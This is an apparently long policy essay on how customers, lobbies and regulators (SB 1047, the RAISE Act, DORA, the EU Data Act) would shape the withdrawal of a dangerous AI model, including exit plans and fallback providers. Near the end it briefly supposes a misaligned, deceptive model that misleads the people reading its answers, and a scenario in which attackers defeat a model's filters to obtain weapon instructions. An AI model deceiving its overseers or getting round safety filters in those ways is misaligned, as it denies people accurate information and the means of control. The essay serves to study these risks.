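Unusually for a law, SB 1047 would have required developers to prepare for withdrawing their models. The California Legislature records ten rounds of amendments between March and August 2024, and several changed who would have lost access in a shutdown.

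The text of 5 June defined a "full shutdown" as covering all copies of a model and all models derived from it, on any computer that the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster controlled, including rented ones. A downstream business that ran its own fine-tuned version in a cloud company's data centre could have lost that version too. The text exempted models released under standard licences that nobody had to negotiate, as open-weight models usually are.

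Later in June the committee proposed limiting the shutdown of derived models to those the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz objected in August that the definition still covered the original model whether or not the developer controlled it. Wiener had said he never intended this, but the firm had a point about the wording. The final text refers to a covered model "controlled by a developer". Under that wording, a shutdown would still have cut off customers who used the model through an API, but a company that had downloaded the model could have kept running it.

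In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi, who supported the bill, regarded this limit as a large exemption for open-weight models. He noted that nobody can shut down every copy of such a model, even if it proves dangerous. So the limit reassured open-source developers and their customers but also reduced the protection for everyone else.

Between mid-June and August, legislators amended the bill to require that a developer shutting down a model "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of "disruptions to critical infrastructure". Of the bill's passages, this one comes closest to a customer's interest. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

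Suppose a provider found that criminals were using its model to attack water companies, while hospitals were using it to sort urgent scans. The provider would have had to consider the disruption to the hospitals before shutting the model down. It might have given them a few more hours, or kept a restricted version running for them. But it only had to weigh the disruption, so it could still have shut everything down at once. The hospitals had no right to notice or a hearing, and a startup selling marketing software would hardly have counted as critical infrastructure.

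The clause could also have helped a provider that wanted to keep its model running. If a government asked why the provider had waited three days, the provider could have cited the hospitals and its legal duty to consider them. The words "as appropriate" would have been easy to argue over.

A less noticed requirement might have helped customers more. Each developer had to describe in its safety plan the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, and to publish the plan with some redactions. A downstream business could then have learned in advance what might lead its provider to withdraw a model, unless the provider had redacted that part for safety or commercial reasons.

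In August, Wiener weakened the bill's enforcement provisions. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill no longer listed full shutdown or deletion of the model as remedies. A court could still issue an injunction against a developer whose wrongful act threatened irreparable harm. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the bar for an injunction as high but reachable. Zvi credits Anthropic with many of the August changes, so a model provider may have shaped the final text more than the startups did.

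The same amendments removed a protection for buyers. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to publish a uniform price list for access to their models and banned unlawful discrimination in price or access. Ramzanali and Rajan later proposed somewhat similar neutrality rules. Calvin says Wiener dropped the uniform pricing requirement after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. A startup might have had good reason to object, such as a negotiated discount. But a campaign that mainly served downstream businesses would probably have tried to fix this provision.

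Unlike SB 1047, California's next attempt, SB 53, did not require developers to keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this difference in July 2025 and proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down such a model in a critical incident.

### Downstream firms that wanted stricter rules

Providers disagreed among themselves over SB 1047, and so did startups. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came to support it after the amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account by supporters of the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Google sells models and also uses them in its own products,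 but the bill would have imposed duties on it as a maker of models.

Fortune (2024) reported in August that some AI startups supported the bill, as did Simon Last, a co-founder of the note-taking software company Notion. Notion is a downstream business, and Xu and colleagues describe a feature it built on Anthropic's API. Last's support shows that a founder whose product relies on someone else's model may want that model's maker to face stricter duties, though it does not show what most of Notion's competitors thought.

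The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, similarly favoured stricter duties on the makers of foundation models under the EU AI Act in 2023. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model cannot inspect how the provider trained it, and may not be able to afford tests for dangerous abilities. If the law leaves those tests to the firm, the firm pays for work that the provider could do more cheaply for all its customers together.

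Buyers gain from safety rules that require a provider to test its model, report faults and explain how it would handle a shutdown, but they lose from rules that make models more expensive, worse or less available. A coalition that opposes all these rules represents only part of its downstream members' interests.

Some opponents of SB 1047 raised concerns about the availability of models. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would "limit startups' access to advanced models" and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. Losing access to models is a concern for businesses that build on them. But IBM and Meta both released open-weight models at the time, so they had their own reasons to defend open release.

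### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, requiring the makers of the most advanced models to adopt plans for preventing catastrophes such as the development of deadly weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill and, in November, were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's disclosure law.

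The American Innovators Network presents itself as a voice for startups, but its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two firms that had led the fight in California. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta. The bill targeted companies of that size and would have placed no new duties on a startup that bought access to their models. The network may sincerely believe that any rule for large developers will eventually reach small ones. That is a reason to oppose a rule early, but it is different from the fear of losing a supplier.

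The money has come from a similar group. Leading the Future, a political fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who prefer national AI rules to separate state laws. Such donors largely avoid Olson's problem of scattered losers, because each has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone.

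The fund's aim overlaps with the push in Washington to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws. A single national rule would spare small software firms from having to follow many state laws. It would also leave fewer governments able to order a model's withdrawal, which would matter to everyone if the federal government were slow to act.

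In Europe, large buyers of AI have lobbied on their own behalf. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the main duties of the EU AI Act. Most of these companies use AI but do not train foundation models. They had a direct interest because the Act also regulates businesses that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The duties on model providers began on schedule that August, but in November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses.

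The table compares the campaigns that concerned a particular law. The judgement of who would have benefited most rests on the demands described above.

| Campaign | Who organised or paid | Who took part | Who would have benefited most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' letter on SB 1047, 2024 | Y Combinator | More than 140 startup founders | Makers of large models; users of open-weight models | Legislators weakened the bill, and Newsom vetoed it |
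| Andreessen Horowitz on SB 1047, 2024 | The firm itself | An investor in nearly 100 AI companies | Makers of models and their investors | The same |
| American Innovators Network on the RAISE Act, 2025 | Backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Startups and investors | Makers of large models | Hochul signed an amended law |
| European company heads on the EU AI Act, 2025 | The companies | More than 40 companies, mostly users of AI | Users of AI, and Mistral | Provider duties began on time; the Commission proposed delaying others |
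| DIGITAL SME Alliance on the EU AI Act, 2023 | A federation of small technology firms | Small technology firms | Buyers of models | The Act put duties on providers |

Users of AI made up most of the membership of both European campaigns. The small firms in one wanted providers to carry more of the burden, and the large companies in the other wanted more time for everyone. Neither group asked the EU to guarantee that a particular model would stay available.

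### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations published a letter supporting open-weight models. According to Xu and colleagues, the signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition, help customers avoid lock-in and let them keep control of the knowledge they build. These arguments are closer to a downstream firm's needs than the objections to SB 1047 were.

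But cloud companies can rent out computers to run open models they didn't train, and developers of open models gain customers. Their interests happen to match the buyers' on this point. In a mathematical analysis by Xu and colleagues, openness does not always benefit buyers. If a law forced a provider to be fully open, customers could switch to a rival so easily that the provider might stop offering a low price to keep them. It would then raise its fee at once, and in some cases the increase would cost customers more than they later gained from openness. This effect can disappear when customers can apply their experience to a rival's model. The signatories defended open weights in general, a much weaker demand than a law requiring them.

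Open weights would protect a customer from a justified recall as well as from an unfair cut-off. If governments follow the advice in the coalition's letter and more businesses move to open weights, those businesses will have less reason to lobby for access to a model, because they will already have it.

Anthropic was the only major company that did not sign the letter directly, according to Axios. In the summer of 2026, it also left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The association had urged Congress to drop three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and Anthropic supported all three. The association said its position reflected a broad consensus of its members and would protect American technology.

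That dispute shows that a provider may leave a large lobby over a security issue, although it concerned chips and so does not show how the association's members would react to a model's withdrawal. A coalition that tried to defend a dangerous model could lose members in the same way, starting with rivals whose own models were safe. Trade associations were more united when they defended Anthropic against the Pentagon's blacklisting, but they were defending fair treatment of contractors in general.

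### Opposing a rule and defending a dangerous model

Most of these coalitions opposed or tried to delay rules about dangers that had not yet materialised, and none defended a model that anyone had shown to be dangerous. The security experts who asked the government to restore Fable 5 in June 2026 came closest, but they did not believe the model was unusually dangerous.

Opposing a rule before anyone has been hurt is much easier than opposing a model's withdrawal afterwards. Andreessen Horowitz could argue that SB 1047 was unnecessary because existing law already punished people who made biological weapons or carried out large cyberattacks. That argument would be much harder to make a week after someone had used a particular model to do so. A founder also risks much less by signing a letter against a future regulation than by publicly defending a model that has hurt people.

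Investors' interests would also depend on how broad the withdrawal was. If one provider had to withdraw one model, a firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies would lose on some and gain on others, and it might prefer to keep quiet. If a government withdrew every model above a certain capability, most of those companies would lose at once, and the firm would have the motive and the money to campaign against it.

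Even then, the coalition would probably deny that the models were dangerous before it argued for keeping dangerous ones. Judging by the campaign against SB 1047, it might question the threshold, call the risk speculative and predict that business would move elsewhere.

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 to halt the development of the most advanced models is a poor test of how customers would behave if a model were withdrawn. Downstream businesses might dislike losing future improvements, but a halt would not in itself take away the models they already use.

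Lobbying before an emergency may matter more than any campaign during one. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to build and maintain a way to shut down their models, and to decide in advance when they would use it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so California could not enforce either requirement. If a provider later hesitates to withdraw a dangerous model, officials may have no clear power to make it act, and customers who want to keep the model will not need to campaign.

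## Whether exit plans and fallback providers would reduce resistance

Governments could require businesses to prepare for a model's withdrawal before anyone proposes withdrawing it. An exit plan is a written and tested procedure for leaving a supplier without stopping the service, and a fallback provider is a second supplier ready to take over. A firm that has both loses less when a model is withdrawn, so it has less reason to resist.

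The hypothetical insurance software firm would lose $1.2 million if its provider disappeared, with $500,000 spent on moving to a rival's model and $700,000 lost because that model gave worse answers. If a tested exit plan made the move quicker and cut its cost to $100,000, the firm's total loss would fall by a third, to $800,000. It would still have a motive to resist, because the plan would not improve the rival model's answers.

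Exit plans and fallback providers could plausibly reduce resistance, but the idea is largely untested. The closest thing to a test is in finance, where regulators already require banks to plan for the loss of a supplier.

### Exit plans in European finance

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must test its exit plan, review it periodically and identify an alternative, which can be another supplier or its own staff and computers.

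Before signing a contract for such a service, the firm must also consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company for other critical work. If the supplier uses subcontractors, the firm must weigh that risk too. For example, a bank whose chatbot vendor runs on Claude would discover this if it did the assessment properly.

A model API almost certainly counts as a technology service under DORA, but whether a firm must plan an exit depends on what it uses the model for. A model that screens payments for fraud probably supports a critical function, while a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours does not. DORA does not bind most of the businesses that a withdrawal would hurt worst, such as AI startups, although a bank could demand an exit plan from a startup that supplies it.

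In interviews for AFM and DNB's *Digital dependence of the financial sector*, banks, insurers and other firms told the two Dutch financial supervisors that losing generative AI would make them slightly less efficient but would not disrupt their core operations. The supervisors expect this to change quickly. The ECB (2025), the eurozone's central bank, held workshops with 13 banks and found that most had built their own models for credit and fraud decisions, which no provider could withdraw, although they ran them on outside clouds that could fail.

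The Dutch firms had exit plans and tested them regularly, but the plans largely left out the loss of several major suppliers at once. Running the same work on two suppliers in parallel almost always proved too expensive and complex.

Some firms also complained that DORA encourages them to use fewer suppliers. Smaller suppliers were leaving the financial sector because they could not or would not meet DORA's requirements, and one complaint was "the fewer providers, the less paperwork". If this effect is large, DORA could leave more firms relying on the same supplier, even though it is meant to prepare them for losing one.

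DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says these include cloud, data centre and network companies and makers of specialised financial technology, a description that leaves out firms whose main business is training foundation models. The overseer can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. For a company with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue, that is up to $1 million a day. But the fines enforce demands for information, inspections and progress reports, and the overseer cannot fine a supplier just for rejecting its recommendations.

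In July 2026, seven weeks after the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models, the European supervisors issued a statement about frontier AI. The announcement from ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, discusses the cyber risks that frontier models create, but not what a bank should do if it loses access to one.

### Britain, the United States and Singapore

British banks must have documented and tested exit strategies for any "material" outsourcing, according to Microsoft's *Managing concentration risk and exit requirements*. The requirement would cover a model API if the bank used it for something important enough.

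The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party, placing it under financial regulators' direct oversight. The first four, named in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), are units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

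Designating Anthropic or OpenAI would help officials learn which banks a withdrawal would hurt. It could also make a withdrawal harder, because the regime exists to keep services running. A provider that had promised regulators uninterrupted service might hesitate to switch off a model when the evidence of danger was incomplete.

American guidance is less strict. In 2023 the federal banking agencies advised banks to plan how they would move a service elsewhere, do the work themselves or stop it if a supplier relationship ended. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers uses from credit decisions to customer service, and includes supplier risk and operational resilience. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover outside suppliers. All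 of this guidance is for banks or their examiners, so it doesn't require model providers to help their customers leave.

Many American banks seem unprepared to stop a model themselves, which is the first step of an exit. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has a reason to publicise the gap. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October regulators in the United States and Europe were examining banks' AI agents and their ability to recover from serious disruptions.

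### The right to switch under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to change supplier, whatever industry they are in. According to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026), the customer gives up to two months' notice, and the supplier then has up to 30 days to complete its part of the move, or up to seven months if it can prove that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The law firm Heuking (2026) considers 30 days realistic only for simple services.

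From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching. They may still impose a penalty for ending a contract early if they disclosed it before the customer signed, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that the switching rules cover most model APIs. A business that pays by the token for access that expands with its needs is in effect buying computing power, as a cloud customer does. The rules probably do not cover ordinary chatbots, whose users buy answers much as streaming subscribers buy music. A legal assistant that only delivers research and drafts also looks more like a streaming service. On that reading, LexisNexis would have switching rights against a model provider, but a law firm might have none against LexisNexis. Courts have the final say, and the Commission's guidance does not bind them.

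These rights would help little in an emergency. They begin when the customer decides to leave, and a dangerous model might be withdrawn before much of the notice period had passed. The customer can take its data and settings, but Gauci finds no right to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A fine-tuned model would therefore stay with the provider. The old supplier also doesn't have to rebuild the customer's service elsewhere.

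The Data Act could still weaken resistance by making it cheaper for firms to leave before any crisis. It does less for a firm that wants to keep a fallback running alongside its main supplier, because even after January 2027 the main supplier may bill the firm for the cost of sending data to the fallback.

### An exit plan for one bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank's chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a day. It mostly answers questions, but it can also block a lost card.

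The bank starts by listing everything the chatbot needs, including the model, the cloud company that supplies it, the prompts, the tool that searches the bank's help pages, the filter that checks each answer and the connection to the card system. Staff ask every supplier which models it uses, because the filter may run on the same model as the chatbot.

They then rank the chatbot's tasks by how long customers can do without them. A thief can spend a lot of money in an hour, so card blocking has to return within five minutes. Questions about mortgages can wait until the next day.

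For most questions, the bank chooses a fallback model from a different provider on a different cloud. For lost cards, it adds a simple online form that needs no model. It signs the fallback contract, completes the security review and reserves computing capacity in advance, because it may not have time later.

Next, the bank replays 500 saved conversations through the fallback, using a copy of the card system so that no real cards get blocked. Staff check what the fallback did as well as what it wrote. If the cases are representative and the fallback makes no errors in 500, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 120 bad conversations a day.

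The plan also needs a trigger and a time limit. The bank switches when the service fails, but a dangerous model may still be working perfectly, so the bank adds a second trigger, such as a safety warning from the provider or an order from a regulator. Card blocking moves to the online form as soon as either happens. For everything else, the manager on duty has 15 minutes to decide whether to switch, and doesn't need to ask a committee.

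Finally, the bank rehearses by sending an hour of real traffic to the fallback model every three months. Once a year, it also turns off both models and has people answer instead.

### How exit plans fail

A fallback is useless if it disappears along with the main model. A bank that buys Claude from both Anthropic and Amazon is protected against an outage at either company, but it would still lose Claude if the model were withdrawn. If it buys two different models through one cloud company, it can survive the withdrawal of either model, but it would lose access to both if that company failed.

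Some fallback plans are documented but would not work in practice. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* describes two warning signs. Either the firm is not close to signing a contract with the alternative supplier, or bringing that supplier in would take longer than the notice period. Anthropic's customers had no notice period in June 2026, so any supplier they still had to approve would not have been ready in time.

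Firms can also mistakenly test their disaster recovery instead of their exit plans. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* distinguishes the two. Recovery means getting a service running again after a disruption, whereas an exit may require the firm to move its data, redesign its controls, repeat security approvals and run two systems side by side. A bank that tests moving Claude from one data centre to another learns little about how it would manage without Claude.

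Tests that check only what an agent says can miss errors in what it does. The fallback might tell a customer that it has blocked a card without sending the command, and comparing its answers with the old model's would not reveal the failure. If the bank uses its main model to grade the fallback's answers, a withdrawal will also remove the grader just when the bank needs to check the replacement.

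### Whether the other providers would have room

Even a sound plan can fail if too many firms carry out the same one. Suppose a provider serves a share s of all demand and disappears. The others must then increase their output by:

extra output = s / (1 − s)

If s is 40%, the others have to produce two thirds more at once. Published estimates of Anthropic's share vary with what they count:

| Share of demand that disappears | Where the share comes from | Extra output the others need |
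|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic, late June 2026 | 21% |
| 32% | Besanson's figure for Anthropic's share of business API usage | 47% |
| 40% | Illustration | 67% |
| 55% | Menlo Ventures' figure for Anthropic's share of API spending | 122% |

Anthropic's share of spending probably overstates the problem, because it charges more per token than many rivals. OpenRouter's customers favour cheap models, so Anthropic's share of traffic there is probably an underestimate.

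The other providers can absorb the demand only if they were using no more than 1 − s of their capacity beforehand, or 68% if the share s is 32%. Providers do not publish how much of their capacity they use, but idle chips cost money, so they have little reason to keep a third of them free. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions in July 2026 and Anthropic's own shortages in 2025 also suggest that spare capacity is scarce.

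Customers could help by postponing work that is not urgent. If they put off 30% of all work, the remaining providers could cope with losing a provider with a 32% share even if they were already using 97% of their capacity. If the lost provider had a 55% share, they could cope only if they had been using no more than 64%. A plan that lists which tasks can wait may therefore be as useful as one that lists another provider.

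The provider's computers would also still exist after a withdrawal. If only one model is withdrawn, the provider can run an older one on the same machines, so capacity is unlikely to be a serious problem. If all its models are withdrawn, cloud companies could rent the machines to rivals. The rivals would have to agree terms, install their models and perhaps adapt their software to unfamiliar chips, which could take too long for a business that needs a working model the same day.

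If 1,000 firms name the same fallback provider and none has reserved capacity, each plan looks sensible but most of them will fail together. No single firm can see this problem in its own plan. The Dutch supervisors intend to search the registers that firms must keep under DORA for signs that many firms use the same suppliers. They could look for shared fallbacks in the same way.

### Withdrawing a model by degrees

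A provider can also reduce the disruption by restricting a model before removing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction, which a provider can combine. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to the bank's chatbot.

| Restriction | What it could mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| On users | Suspicious accounts lose access, and the bank keeps it |
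| On frequency | The chatbot can handle only 2,000 conversations a day |
| On abilities | The provider blocks certain answers or shortens the text the model can read |
| On uses | The model can answer questions but cannot block cards |
| Shutdown | The bank switches to its fallback |

O'Brien and colleagues want providers' contracts to reserve the right to impose such restrictions, so that customers expect them. Providers would also set thresholds for action in advance and agree fallbacks with customers whose failure could endanger people. In one of their scenarios, opposition forces use AI agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The provider limits how many requests customers can send, but exempts those such as emergency services and energy companies.

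In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a more capable one, which then gives out instructions for making a biological weapon. The provider considers keeping trusted customers connected, but shuts the model down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues also feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once it ran inside many products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but other businesses had not yet built much on either. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), recommends the same restrictions as one of several layers of defence. In June 2026 the US government took a similar approach to restoring access when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before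 the public got Fable 5 back.

Graduated restrictions should reduce resistance, since many customers would keep some of what they pay for. But they would also encourage firms to lobby for exemptions. American farmers used similar lobbying to keep their exemptions from the methyl bromide ban for more than a decade.

If the model is misaligned, exempting trusted customers would not make it safe. The provider could instead stop the model from using tools, so that it could only write answers and a person would have to carry out every action. That would limit the damage, although a deceptive model could still mislead the people who read its answers. Neither measure works for open-weight models.

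### When no comparable model is left

The main objection to exit plans is that most of them depend on another frontier model. If a whole class of models were withdrawn, the fallback would be withdrawn too. The Pentagon's move to several suppliers has the same weakness.

Without any capable model, the insurance software firm would have to spend $2 million on recruiting and training people, and would then lose $18 million in profit because of their wages. If an exit plan halved the $2 million, the total would still be $19 million. That is more than the $12 million the firm is worth, so the owners would close it with or without the plan, and would have just as much reason to fight the withdrawal in either case.

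O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers could fall back on ordinary software or human operators. For some tasks, these fallbacks cost little to maintain. The bank's form for lost cards is one example, and it works without any AI.

Keeping people on standby would cost far more. If a person needs six minutes for each of the chatbot's 20,000 daily conversations, the work takes 2,000 hours a day. At 6.5 productive hours per person, the bank would need 308 people. Paying them $50,000 each would cost $15.4 million a year. If the bank covered only the most urgent 5% of conversations, it would need 16 people, at $800,000 a year.

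The bank could instead train 308 employees from other departments for two days a year. At $250 a day, that would cost $154,000, though the employees' usual work would stop during an emergency. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a bank can afford to keep a few vital services ready but not to duplicate the whole chatbot.

Human skills also fade without practice. The Dutch supervisors found that many financial firms no longer have the expertise to run their own data centres securely, so going back to them is not realistic. A bank's call centre could lose its skills in the same way. Practice costs money and brings in no sales, so firms that skip it can undercut those that don't, and many probably will unless a regulator requires it of everyone.

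O'Brien and colleagues note that for some work, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it could be safer to limit the use of AI in the first place than to plan a fallback.

A startup whose only product is an AI coding assistant has no manual version to offer, so no exit plan would save it if a whole class of models were withdrawn. But legislators are likely to worry more about hospitals, banks and power companies. If these institutions could manage without AI for a few weeks, a provider that wanted to keep a dangerous model running would lose its most persuasive argument, even if many startups still failed.
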